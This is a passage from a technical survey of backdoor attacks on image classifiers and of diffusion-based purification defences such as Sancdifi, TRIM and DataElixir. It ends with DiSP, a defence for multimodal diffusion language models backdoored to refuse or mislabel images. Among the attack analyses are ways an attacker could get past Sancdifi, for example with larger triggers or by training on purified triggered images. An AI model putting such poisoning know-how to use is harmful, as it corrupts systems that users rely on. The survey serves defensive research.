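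InvLBA, from Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, targets people who enlarge a small dataset with generated images. Partway through denoising, it changes the compressed image $z_t$ to

$$z'_t=(1+w)\,z_t+b .$$

The attacker trains $w$ and $b$ so that a stand-in classifier assigns the resulting images to the target class. The attacker also limits how far any value can move. By this stage the image has its rough content, and the remaining denoising steps help hide the change. All poisoned images belong to the target class from the start, so their labels are correct.

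Xiang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the target class, which is about 2% of a balanced dataset with ten classes. ASR averaged 72% over six datasets, compared with 25% for the best earlier method, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. It ranged from 98% on CIFAR-10 to 40% on a dataset with 196 types of car. When 20 people tried to pick the poisoned image out of groups of five, they were wrong 80.2% of the time, compared with the 80% expected from guessing.

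The change also partly survived DataElixir, a defence that purifies training images with a diffusion model. ASR fell by 16 to 21 points on three datasets but stayed above 50%. The attacker presumably has to pass a photograph through the same altered denoising process to add the trigger, so a physical object such as a cone would not work as the trigger in this attack.

### Whether a salient region helps the attacker

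Placing a trigger in a salient region gives a modest advantage in some settings, but the evidence does not support a general rule. In the most direct test in images, Liao and colleagues' lane attack compared mud placed by the heatmap with mud placed at random on CULane. Heatmap placement raised ASR on LaneATT by 0.7 points for disappearance, 3.3 for rotation and 5.7 for the shift. On RESA, the gains were 3.9, 6.9 and 7.5 points. The RESA gains average 6.1 points, slightly less than the 6.77 given in the paper's text.

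The heatmap did better in all six comparisons, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, even though none of the runs was repeated. But mask size had a much larger effect. Enlarging the mask from 10×10 to 40×40 pixels raised ASR for the shift on LaneATT from 32% to 74%.

Placement explains only part of DBALD's lead over earlier attacks. On LaneATT, randomly placed mud had an average ASR of 73%, above the best earlier attack's 64%. On RESA it averaged 67%, slightly below the best earlier attack, so DBALD's lead there depended on the heatmap. The attacker also needs a heatmap made for the target model. When Liao and colleagues attacked RESA with positions chosen for LaneATT, ASR for the shift was 71.5%, closer to the 69.4% for random positions than to the 76.9% for positions chosen for RESA.

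A study of federated transfer learning found a much larger difference. In this form of training, a server trains the layers that extract image features and freezes them, and several clients then jointly train the remaining layers on their private data. Arazzi, Nocera and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Focus*, describe an attack by some of the clients. It uses Grad-CAM to find the region that matters most in each image and fills it with a pattern optimised to resemble the target class. They compared this with a similarly optimised patch in a corner, and with a corner patch plus random noise over the important region:

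| Dataset | Corner patch | Corner patch, object hidden by noise | Pattern in the Grad-CAM region |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 40.0% | 91.1% |
| CINIC-10 | 22.3% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 7.8% | 23.4% | 72.1% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 18.9% | 33.3% | 86.5% |

Hiding the object accounts for only 4 to 16 points of the gain. Position alone does not explain the rest, because the size and shape of the Grad-CAM region also vary with the image. The attack became weaker when Arazzi and colleagues shrank the region by raising the threshold for including a pixel. The frozen layers also give an advantage to a pattern made of features they already detect.

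The attack may not depend much on the backdoor. ASR stayed above 60% when only one of 100 clients was malicious, so an image whose main object has been replaced with features of the target class might also fool a clean classifier. The edit is also far easier to see than a corner patch. On CIFAR-10, the LPIPS distance between the edited and original images was 0.135, compared with 0.002 for an earlier attack with an optimised trigger.

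In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) varied the position, size and colour of square triggers across more than 10,000 backdoored classifiers. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, small triggers generally worked worse in the middle of the image than in the corners, but position hardly mattered once the square was 8% as wide as the image. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the middle worked well and the corners mostly failed. Trigger size mattered more than the poison rate.

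Liao and colleagues cite the study by Abad and colleagues to support the claim that triggers work better in regions of high attention, but the study does not test that claim. It compared five fixed positions and concluded that none is always best. The middle position is at best a rough stand-in for the salient region, since a digit or a centred object would be there. If the stand-in is fair, the results on digits suggest that salient placement has a drawback, because a small trigger has to compete with the details the classifier already uses.

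The clearest negative result comes from outside image models. In *TrojanTO*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) attacked models that choose a simulated robot's next movement from its past states and actions. The trigger changes three of the numbers describing the robot's current state. For a walking robot, they used Grad-CAM to find the three most salient and three least salient numbers. Both sets made worse triggers than randomly chosen numbers, and other gradient-based selection methods showed no correlation with success.

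They give no figures for this comparison. ASR for the walking robot was 88% with one random set of three numbers and 1% with another, so the result could depend on which random sets they drew. It is also uncertain how far the result carries over to images, where neighbouring pixels form objects and a trigger can cover an object.

All these methods measure salience before the attack, but training can change which regions are salient. Abad and colleagues put a black square in the top left corner of CIFAR-10 images and compared Grad-CAM maps from clean and backdoored classifiers. The clean classifiers' maps did not highlight the square, while those of backdoored GoogLeNet, ResNet and VGG networks shifted towards it. A patch in an unimportant corner can therefore become salient once the backdoor works, so a defender can look for it without knowing how the attacker chose the spot.

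## Salient conditional diffusion: cleaning the regions a classifier relies on

The pixels in a working trigger patch are usually among those that most influence a backdoored classifier, so a defender can start cleaning there. Sancdifi, the defence by May and colleagues, purifies those pixels, keeping the rest of the image fixed and using it to guide the restoration. The suspect classifier then labels the cleaned image.

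The backdoor remains in the classifier, so the defender has to clean every image before classifying it. In return, the defender does not need the classifier's weights and can protect a model that runs on someone else's server.

May and colleagues released the method in January 2023 and revised the full paper in May 2023. The two versions differ in some results, including the main one. The team also presented a short version, *Salient Conditional Diffusion for Backdoors* (May, Tatro and colleagues, 2023), as a spotlight at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

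### Purifying the whole image

Sancdifi builds on DiffPure, a defence against adversarial examples that Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). Adversarial examples are images with small changes that make a classifier give a wrong label, even though nobody has tampered with the classifier. DiffPure purifies the whole image by adding noise up to a time $t^*$ and then denoising.

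Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise always brings clean and tampered images closer together. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the distributions of clean and tampered images after noising to time $t$, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\le 0 ,$$

where the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how easy it is to tell the two distributions apart. Since noise also destroys content, $t^*$ has to be a compromise. On a scale where 1 is pure noise, the best values on CIFAR-10 were between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack.

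A trigger patch needs more noise than that, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose a clean image and its triggered copy differ by $\delta$. After noising, each becomes a Gaussian cloud with the same spread, and the divergence between the clouds is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\,\|\delta\|^2 .$$

Diffusion models usually put pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1. In one of Nie and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker could change each of an image's 3,072 values by at most 0.063 on this scale, so $\|\delta\|^2$, the sum of the squared changes, is at most about 12. A white 3×3 patch changes only 27 values, but it changes each by 1 on a mid-grey background, which makes $\|\delta\|^2$ 27, and by 2 on a black one, which makes it 108.

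DiffPure used $t^*=0.1$ in that test. With the standard linear noise schedule, reducing the patch to the same divergence takes a $t^*$ of about 0.15 on grey and 0.26 on black. May and colleagues' experiments fit this estimate. When they purified whole CIFAR-10 images, ASR was 90% after 100 of 1,000 steps, 14% after 200 and 11% after 300.

The extra noise can greatly reduce accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 32×32 photographs, 300 steps of whole-image purification lowered clean accuracy by 47 percentage points. Sancdifi is meant to apply that much noise to the trigger without applying it to the rest of the image.

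Sun, Pang and colleagues (*Mask and Restore*, 2023) also tested DiffPure against visible patches. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, it reduced ASR from 99% to about 16%. Before purification, the classifier correctly labelled only 1% of the triggered images, so the test must have excluded images from the target class. The 16% is therefore attack success that remained after purification, whereas May and colleagues' 11% is about what a classifier without a backdoor would score if their test included the target class.

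### Choosing which pixels to clean

A backdoored classifier might label a 32×32 photograph of a truck "frog" because the photograph has a white 3×3 square in the corner. This trigger covers nine of the image's 1,024 pixels, or 0.9%.

The defender first gets the classifier's five most probable classes for the image. "Frog" comes first, and the others might be "truck", "car", "ship" and "aeroplane". RISE then makes a saliency map for each class. The same 2,000 masked queries can produce all five maps if each query returns a probability for every class. RISE normally uses these probabilities, which a service that returns only a label would not provide, so "black-box" here means that the defender can see the probabilities but not the weights.

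For each class $k$ with saliency map $S_k$, the defender keeps the 95% of pixels with the lowest scores:

$$M_k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{where } S_k\le \text{the 95th percentile of } S_k,\\ 0 & \text{elsewhere.}\end{cases}$$

The zeros mark the salient 5%, about 51 pixels. RISE maps vary smoothly, like the random masks that Petsiuk and colleagues use to make them. If the "frog" map has one peak, at the trigger, the 51 pixels will form a blob roughly seven pixels across, wide enough to cover the square with some margin.

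The final mask is the product of the five:

$$A=\prod_{k} M_k .$$

A pixel stays fixed only if all five masks have a 1 there, so the region to clean is the union of the five salient regions. It contains about 51 pixels if the regions coincide and about 256 if they do not overlap, so between 5% and 25% of the photograph receives the strong noise.

The trigger needs to be in at least one of the five regions. The maps for the other classes will probably mark parts of the truck, which adds clean pixels to the area the diffusion model has to restore. May and colleagues use five classes because they also want good top-5 results, which count a classifier as correct if the right class is among its five most probable.

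The cutoff is relative, so some pixels always fall in the top 5%, even if the photograph has no trigger. On a clean picture of a truck, they might be the wheels or the cab. Sancdifi disturbs the most informative parts of every image without testing whether the image is suspicious, which is one reason it lowers accuracy on clean images.

### A strong pass and a weak pass

The strong pass adds noise to the salient region only. If $x_0$ is the photograph and $x_t$ is its noised version at step $t$, the mixture is

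$$\hat x_t=A\odot x_0+(1-A)\odot x_t .$$

May and colleagues start from step 300 of 1,000 for the two CIFAR datasets and step 450 for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64×64 photographs. The diffusion model then denoises one step at a time. After each step it produces a whole image $u$, and the method puts the fixed pixels back:

$$\hat x_{t-1}=A\odot x_0+(1-A)\odot u .$$

The weak pass starts from the result and swaps the roles of the two regions by replacing $A$ with $1-A$. It adds only 100 steps of noise to the less salient pixels and keeps the newly restored ones fixed. This is meant to disrupt triggers that spread over the whole image.

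The fixed pixels help because the network estimates the noise at each location from both that location and the surrounding image. Next to a noised wheel, for example, it has the clean outline of the truck and the road. A restored wheel fits those surroundings and resembles what the network learned from clean photographs, while nothing in the surroundings supports a white square. In one of May and colleagues' examples, whole-image purification destroyed a face that Sancdifi preserved.

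Sancdifi's published equations may use the fixed pixels less well than they could. May and colleagues cite RePaint for this kind of conditioning, but RePaint adds noise to the known pixels to match the noise level of each step, whereas Sancdifi's equations leave them clean. The network then receives a noisy patch in a noiseless photograph, a combination that does not occur in its training.

The procedure is also slow because each CIFAR image needs about 2,000 classifier queries and 400 denoising steps. Nie and colleagues considered whole-image purification too slow for real-time tasks, even though it doesn't require computing saliency maps.

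### How much of the trigger is left

May and colleagues point out in their presentation slides that the noised pixels still contain a "signature" of the original image, unlike the blank hole in ordinary inpainting. This signature helps the diffusion model restore features such as a wheel, but it also preserves some of the trigger.

How much remains depends on the noise schedule. The usual linear schedule raises $\beta_t$ evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. *Physical-State-Guided Diffusion Sampling for Full-Waveform Inversion* (2026) gives a continuous form that makes the calculation easy. With $\tau=t/1000$,

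$$\bar\alpha_t=\exp(-0.1\,\tau-9.95\,\tau^2).$$

The share of the signal left is $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. The main alternative is the cosine schedule, which Nichol and Dhariwal (2021), in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, introduced because the linear one destroys small images faster than necessary:

$$\bar\alpha_t=\frac{f(\tau)}{f(0)},\qquad f(\tau)=\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\tau+0.008}{1.008}\cdot\frac{\pi}{2}\right).$$

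The two schedules give very different amounts of noise at the same step:

| Step (of 1,000) | Linear: signal left | Linear: noise | Cosine: signal left | Cosine: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 450 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

May and colleagues describe their schedule as linear, but they also write that they used ready-made models from OpenAI's improved-diffusion code, rescaled from 4,000 steps to 1,000. The code's documentation, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *improved-diffusion*, lists 4,000-step models for CIFAR-10 and 64×64 ImageNet photographs, and all of these models use the cosine schedule. It lists none for CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so May and colleagues may have trained those themselves, perhaps with the linear schedule suggested as a default in the documentation.

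The difference between the schedules matters for reproducing the method, because 300 steps on the cosine schedule leave as much signal as about 150 on the linear one.

Under the linear schedule, noise makes a white trigger pixel (value 1) darker than a mid-grey neighbour (value 0) only 2% of the time after 100 steps, but 28% of the time after 300 steps, when single pixels have become unreliable. The average of the nine trigger pixels is still 0.63 at that point, with a standard deviation of 0.26, so the network still has evidence of a bright spot. Whether the square disappears depends largely on how rare such squares are in the clean images the network learned from, not on the noise alone.

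May and colleagues explain the removal differently. A small patch contains many high frequencies, and they argue that diffusion makes high frequencies decay fastest. That is true of heat spreading through a material, but the forward process of a diffusion model shrinks every frequency by the same factor, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, and adds equal noise to all of them. Fine detail disappears first only because it is usually fainter than broad shapes. The edges of a white square are not faint, so they can outlast the natural texture around them.

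### Results against a visible patch

In the revised paper's main test, with a ResNet-50 classifier on CIFAR-100, Sancdifi reduced ASR from 100% to 1% and lowered clean accuracy by 10 percentage points. The January version covered five combinations of dataset and classifier and compared Sancdifi with four other defences. Two of these change the classifier's weights. Adversarial retraining trains the classifier on adversarial examples, while fine-pruning deletes some neurons and retrains the rest. The other two change only the input. Manifold projection moves the input closer to typical clean images, and down-sampling lowers its resolution.

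Each cell gives CAR in percentage points, then ASR in percent:

| Dataset and classifier | Sancdifi | Adversarial retraining | Fine-pruning | Manifold projection | Down-sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 2 / 12 | 6 / 9 | −1 / 36 | −1 / 100 | 5 / 100 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 18 / 0 | 20 / 1 | 15 / 1 | 6 / 33 | 21 / 98 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 7 / 3 | 27 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 2 / 99 | 16 / 99 |
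| CIFAR-100, EfficientNet-B7 | 16 / 1 | 26 / 0 | 18 / 1 | −2 / 6 | 10 / 95 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 26 / 1 | 15 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 76 | 4 / 100 |

Sancdifi nearly eliminated the attack in all five settings. The 12% attack success rate on CIFAR-10 is close to the 10% expected without a backdoor. The loss of accuracy varied much more, from 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 to 26 on CIFAR-100 with ViT, a transformer. A 26-point loss would make the defence unusable for most purposes.

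The table shows that Sancdifi was the most reliable of the three defences that leave the model's weights unchanged, which is a narrower claim than May and colleagues' description of it as state of the art. Manifold projection did well on EfficientNet, though, cutting ASR to 6% and slightly improving clean accuracy. Down-sampling hardly affected the patch in any setting, so it is a weak baseline.

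A defender who can change the weights would often do better with fine-pruning. On ViT, fine-pruning achieved the same ASR as Sancdifi while losing 1 point of accuracy instead of 26, and on Tiny-ImageNet it was better on both measures. Sancdifi was clearly better only on CIFAR-10. The revised paper compares Sancdifi with a different set of four defences. Neither set is large enough to establish that a method is the best available.

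CAR and ASR also do not measure whether a triggered photograph gets its correct label after cleaning. If the classifier labels the cleaned photograph of a truck "ship", the attack has failed by the usual definition, but the user still gets a wrong answer.

### Top-5 results and the two accuracy costs

The top-5 ASR is the share of triggered images for which the target is among the classifier's five most probable classes. For Sancdifi on CIFAR-10, it was 55%, which is almost no evidence that the trigger survived. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the chance level averages exactly 50% across them, and it can be somewhat higher or lower for a particular target class.

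CIFAR-100 gives a more useful test because top-5 ASR would be 5% by chance. Sancdifi's top-5 ASR was 7% with ResNet-50, 13% with EfficientNet and 18% with ViT. With EfficientNet and ViT, cleaned images therefore still seem to push the classifier towards the target class, though rarely enough to change its top prediction.

The revised paper also reports two different results for what appears to be the same test. Its main table gives a CAR of 10 points and an ASR of 1% for the patch on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50. A table about the number of noise steps gives 18 points and 0% with the same settings. The January version had 18 points and 0% in both tables, so May and colleagues probably reran the main experiment without updating the other table.

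An 8-point change between runs is plausible. In the January version, Sancdifi lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images by 18 points for the classifier with the patch backdoor, 9 for one with a TrojanNN backdoor and 5 for one with a faint, image-wide trigger. The clean images and the diffusion model should be the same in all three tests, so much of the difference must come from how each trained classifier responds to the restored images. The results are whole numbers without error bars, so the true drop on CIFAR-100 could be well outside the range from 10 to 18 points.

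### How much the mask helps

May and colleagues tested the mask by comparing Sancdifi with purification of the whole image, as in DiffPure. Each cell again gives CAR, then ASR:

| Dataset (ResNet-50) | Whole image, 100 steps | Whole image, 200 steps | Whole image, 300 steps | Sancdifi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 / 90 | 5 / 14 | 9 / 11 | 2 / 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 / 42 | 31 / 1 | 47 / 0 | 18 / 0 (revised: 10 / 1) |
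| Tiny-ImageNet | 2 / 99 | 2 / 47 | 13 / 9 | 7 / 3 |

On CIFAR-100, 200 steps without the mask were enough to reduce ASR to 1%, but lost 31 points. With the mask, 300 steps lost only 10 or 18 points, so the mask saved 13 to 21 points, which is a large gain. Comparing both methods at 300 steps overstates the benefit, because the method without the mask lost 47 points at that setting but did not need the extra 100 steps.

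The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10, where 200 steps without the mask lowered accuracy by only 3 points more than Sancdifi did and left a similar ASR. On Tiny-ImageNet, Sancdifi did better on both measures than 300 steps without the mask, even though its strong pass used 450 steps.

After 100 steps on the whole image, ASR was 42% on CIFAR-100 and 90% on CIFAR-10, and accuracy also fell more on CIFAR-100. The number of classes may not fully explain this difference. More of both the trigger and the content had disappeared on CIFAR-100, as one would expect if the CIFAR-100 model used the linear schedule and the CIFAR-10 model used the cosine one. Differences between the two backdoored classifiers could also be responsible.

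The comparison shows that restricting the strong noise to a small region preserves accuracy, but not that choosing the *salient* region contributes to this. On clean images, a random region of the same size might reduce accuracy even less, because it would usually miss the details that the classifier relies on. The saliency maps matter for finding the trigger, since a random mask covering 5% to 25% of the image would contain any given trigger pixel only 5% to 25% of the time.

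A fairer test of the maps would compare RISE, at the same mask size, with a method of finding the patch that needs less computation, and would report how often the mask covers all nine trigger pixels. The low ASRs suggest that the mask usually covers enough of them, but the weak pass and the classifier's sensitivity to a damaged trigger also lower the ASR.

### Faint triggers and adversarial examples

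The strong pass cannot do much about a trigger that covers the whole image, because it leaves 75% to 95% of the pixels untouched. May and colleagues tested the BadNets variant with a faint, image-wide pattern. They also tested TrojanNN and PGD, a standard method of making adversarial examples. All three tests used CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50:

| Attack | Sancdifi, CAR / ASR | Without the weak pass, CAR / ASR |
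|---|---|---|
| Faint image-wide trigger | 5 / 20 | 1 / 84 |
| TrojanNN patch | 9 / 1 | 4 / 1 |
| PGD adversarial examples | 18 / 0 | 13 / 8 |

The weak pass reduced ASR for the faint trigger from 84% to 20%. It made no difference to the TrojanNN patch, which the strong pass had already removed. In every test it lowered clean accuracy by another 4 or 5 points, and a defender has to accept this loss on all images because they don't know the type of trigger.

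Even with the weak pass, Sancdifi performed worse against the faint trigger than against any other backdoor attack. The top-5 ASR was 72%, against a chance level of 5%, so the trigger still had a strong influence. All four rival defences in the January version reduced the ordinary ASR to 1% or less. Manifold projection did so without access to the weights and lowered accuracy by 4 points, while fine-pruning raised accuracy by 3 points.

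The ranking of defences against faint triggers is therefore almost the reverse of the ranking against visible patches. Methods that slightly alter the whole image can break a faint trigger but leave a conspicuous patch working. Sancdifi's strong pass removes conspicuous patches but can miss faint triggers.

May and colleagues improved the result against the faint trigger by extending the weak pass from 100 to 150 steps. ASR fell from 20% to 3%, and top-5 ASR fell from 72% to 33%. They describe the effect on ordinary patch attacks as small, but CAR rose from 18 to 23 points for those attacks and from 5 to 15 for the classifier with the faint trigger. On the linear schedule, the extra 50 steps reduce the remaining signal only from 0.95 to 0.89 but increase the noise from 0.32 to 0.46.

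The PGD result is interesting because earlier work had suggested that protecting a classifier against adversarial examples can make it more vulnerable to backdoors. Sancdifi reduced PGD's success rate to 0%, compared with 8% for adversarial retraining, with a similar loss of accuracy. In their slides, May and colleagues also report CIFAR-10 results of 11% for Sancdifi and 88% for Februus, an earlier defence that replaces a salient region but has no equivalent of the weak pass.

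### Using a borrowed diffusion model

Sancdifi needs a diffusion model trained on clean images similar to those the classifier handles. Someone who rents a classifier may not have enough trusted images to train one. May and colleagues therefore repeated the patch test with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection whose classes include those of the CIFAR datasets.

On CIFAR-10, CAR rose from 2 to 8 points and ASR from 12% to 17%. On CIFAR-100, CAR rose from 18 to 24 points and ASR from 0% to 6%. With the borrowed model, accuracy was about 6 points lower and a few more attacks succeeded, but most of the protection remained.

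This transfer is easy because the ImageNet model was trained on images of the same sorts of objects. A defender with medical scans or industrial photographs could not expect the same result. Sun and colleagues found a related weakness in purification generally. When photographs differ from the diffusion model's training images, even just in resolution, the output can look right overall but have details that mislead the classifier.

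### Attackers who know about the defence

May and colleagues created their backdoors with the TrojanZoo software at its default settings, so the attacks were not designed to counter Sancdifi. Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure more strictly by letting attackers compute gradients through the entire purification process. When attackers could change each pixel value by at most 0.063, a classifier that was 89.0% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images still labelled 70.6% of the attacked images correctly.

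Randomness contributed a lot to that result. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising with a deterministic version, accuracy under attack fell to 39.9%. Attack methods later improved, and *DiffAttack* (2023) presents a successful one built specifically for diffusion purification. These defences can therefore look much stronger against ordinary attacks than against attacks by someone who has studied them.

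Sancdifi's settings give an attacker several opportunities, the simplest of which is to use a larger trigger. Each saliency map marks about 51 pixels of a 32×32 image, more than enough to cover a 3×3 trigger, and May and colleagues chose the 95% cut knowing how big their trigger was. An 8×8 patch has 64 pixels. Even if every pixel marked by the target class's map lies within the patch, at least 12 of the patch's pixels escape the strong pass unless one of the other four maps covers them.

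An attacker can also choose a trigger that the diffusion model is likely to restore. Unlike a white square, a traffic cone on a road is common in clean photographs. If the noised pixels still show a cone-like shape, the most plausible restoration may be another cone. The mud and cones in the lane-detection attack would be a good test of this weakness. Fang and Choromanska's attack suggests that an attacker could also train the classifier so that its saliency maps point away from the trigger.

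More directly, the attacker could prepare for purification during training by running triggered photographs through Sancdifi, labelling the results with the target class and adding them to the poisoned data. The classifier would then learn to respond to any trace of the trigger that remains after cleaning. Some trace may well remain, because at 300 steps on the linear schedule, the noised pixels still retain 63% of the trigger's original strength before denoising begins. A defender could add more noise, but that would lower clean accuracy further.

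## Other defences that clean selected regions, and how they fail

Defences were already looking for triggers in the image region that most influences a classifier before Sancdifi used diffusion models for this purpose. Defences of this kind differ in how they find the region and what they do with it.

### Testing a region or repainting it

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses the salient region to detect attacks. It computes a Grad-CAM map for the classifier's prediction and keeps every pixel that scores above 15% of the maximum. This region often includes part of the real object, so the method also computes maps for two other classes that the image might contain and subtracts them. It then pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean images and counts how many the classifier assigns to the class it predicted for the original image. If the region contains a trigger, most of them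 are assigned to that class, which rarely happens with a piece of an ordinary object.

A large region can also change predictions by covering parts of the image. SentiNet therefore pastes the same shape again, filled with random noise, and records the classifier's average confidence, which tends to be lower for larger shapes. The method fits a curve to both measurements from clean images and flags any image that falls too far outside it.

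On a backdoored face recogniser, SentiNet detected 365 of 368 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 0.3% of clean images. On the traffic-sign detector from the BadNets experiments, it detected 114 of 134 attacks with a flower sticker and wrongly flagged 13% of clean signs. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the coarse Grad-CAM map, which had 12×12 cells, so the selected region included unrelated parts of the sign.

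A defence that only detects attacks leaves the user without a prediction, which is a problem for a self-driving car approaching a sign. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) instead covers the part of the image that scores highest on the Grad-CAM map with a grey box, then fills the gap using a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of image generator. The defender trains the GAN on clean, unlabelled images with random holes. The defender removes the largest region whose removal lowers accuracy on clean test images by less than 2 percentage points.

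Across four datasets, Februus reduced the attack success rate from 100% to at most 0.25% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 to 1.7 points. It took 6 to 30 milliseconds per image, far less time than a method that needs thousands of queries. However, it did far worse in May and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, so these results may not hold for other triggers and classifiers.

### Purification without a saliency map

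Some diffusion defences do not use a saliency map to find influential regions. ZIP (2023) and SampDetox (2024) purify incoming images, while *DATAELIXIR* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) purifies the training set. It trains a classifier on the suspect data, then noises and denoises each training image several times and tracks how the classifier labels it. A poisoned picture of a bird labelled "airplane" tends to switch to "bird" once the trigger is gone, while a clean picture usually keeps its label.

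The attacker's target should be the label with an unusually large and varied group of images whose predicted label changes during purification. DataElixir replaces those images with purified versions, corrects their labels and trains a new classifier. In tests against nine attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 11 to 85 percentage points lower than with four rival methods.

### TRIM: repainting one region at a time

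*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) removes whole regions to test directly whether they matter, whereas a saliency map estimates which pixels matter. Its method, TRIM, first divides the photograph into regions with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation model. For the truck that a white square causes to be classified as a "frog", these regions might include a wheel, a window, the road and the square. TRIM discards any region that covers more than 25% of the image, since it is probably the main object or the background.

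TRIM then repaints each remaining region $i$ on its own and asks the classifier $f$ for a new label. If $\hat x_i$ is the photograph $x$ with that region repainted, TRIM flags the region when

$$f(\hat x_i)\neq f(x).$$

Repainting the wheel leaves the answer at "frog", but repainting the square changes it to "truck". Finally, TRIM joins all the flagged regions, repaints them in the original photograph and gives the result to the classifier.

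This procedure needs only the classifier's label, whereas RISE normally needs its probabilities. Unlike Sancdifi, it erases a suspicious region completely, so the diffusion model has no trace of the trigger to restore. TRIM uses Stable Diffusion to fill the erased region in large images. For small images, such as those in CIFAR-10, it uses a classical algorithm that spreads neighbouring colours into the gap, so the CIFAR-10 results are not evidence about diffusion models.

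Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested TRIM on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: ASR before | CIFAR-10: ASR after | ImageNet-10: ASR before | ImageNet-10: ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 97.2% | 3.3% | 96.0% | 6.0% |
| Blended | 100% | 6.1% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Simulated physical patch | 100% | 4.7% | 88.6% | 5.2% |
| Patch with correct training labels | 99.0% | 1.2% | 97.2% | 2.1% |
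| Patch that varies in look and position | 93.5% | 3.6% | 10.5% | 5.9% |
| Two patches | 91.6% | 3.5% | not given | not given |
| Several scattered pieces | 88.2% | 2.0% | not given | not given |
| Different pattern for each image | 98.1% | 16.3% | not given | not given |
| Natural-looking object | not given | not given | 91.6% | 5.1% |

The lowest ASR in these tests was 1.16%, for a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 10 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1 to 6 points on ImageNet-10, because TRIM sometimes removes parts of clean images. If repainting part of a truck in a clean image changes a correct label, TRIM treats that part as a trigger and removes it, which usually makes the final label wrong.

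TRIM did worst when each image had its own trigger. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy explain that these triggers are harder to isolate as a region and rarely resemble ones TRIM has already found. When they ran ZIP on the first five attacks in the table, the average ASR was 35% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet-10, compared with 4% and 5% for TRIM.

The blended trigger in these tests was probably a small, partly transparent patch, since the triggers were 3×3 pixels and TRIM can't repaint a region that covers more than a quarter of the image. Blending often means mixing a faint picture into the whole image, and the removal of this trigger is weak evidence about patterns of that size.

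### TRIM's settings and cost

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy chose the 25% area limit by experiment. ASR was lowest with limits of 20% to 30%, at about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 3% on ImageNet-10. With a limit of 10%, TRIM missed more triggers, and ASR rose to 7.5% and 10.5%. It was also higher without any limit, at 8.5% and 10.6%.

Clean accuracy can depend heavily on TRIM's settings. In a separate test on ImageNet-10, the classifier was 79.1% accurate without a defence. Accuracy was 78.5% when TRIM could select 15% of the candidate regions for cleaning, but only 38.2% when it could select half. The increase to half also raised ASR from 3.6% to 12.1%. These figures do not support the claim by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy that TRIM is robust across a wide range of settings.

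TRIM saves time by storing a numerical description of each region it tests and reusing the result for similar regions. After 1,000 images, it had to repaint only 10% of the candidate regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet-10. But reusing results can also spread mistakes. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy lowered the similarity required for a match from 0.95 to 0.80, clean accuracy fell from 73.1% to 24.9%.

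Stable Diffusion takes about 5.9 seconds to repaint a region, so repainting all of the roughly 50 candidate regions in an ImageNet-10 photograph one at a time would take nearly five minutes. The reported average is about 7 seconds per image, so the defence must either keep most regions out of the diffusion model or process them together. A lighter version, with a smaller segmentation model and the classical repainting algorithm, takes about 0.02 seconds each for segmentation and repainting.

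### DiSP: retraining a model on its own cleaned answers

Wan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, applied a similar idea to language models that answer questions about pictures. These models generate text by diffusion, starting with an answer made entirely of blanks and filling in the words over several steps. An image encoder converts the picture into a list of vectors, called visual tokens, which the model takes as input. Training on partly blank answers teaches the models to handle missing words, and Wan and colleagues found that they also work well when visual tokens are missing.

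In the main attack, a black 20×20-pixel patch made the model refuse to answer, insert a fixed marker or describe a dog as a boat. The attacker usually poisoned 20% of the training examples. The defender has the whole training set and controls training, but does not know which examples are poisoned and has no trusted ones.

Diffusion Self-Purification (DiSP) first trains a model on the suspect data, so the model learns the backdoor. It then scores each training example's visual tokens by how much they influence the model's first prediction, when the whole answer is still blank. A backdoored model tends to give the attacker's answer a high probability from the start, so the trigger should strongly influence this prediction.

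Let $p$ be the model's probabilities for the possible words at one position in the answer. Replacing visual token $i$ with a blank changes its vector by $\Delta e_i$. The score is

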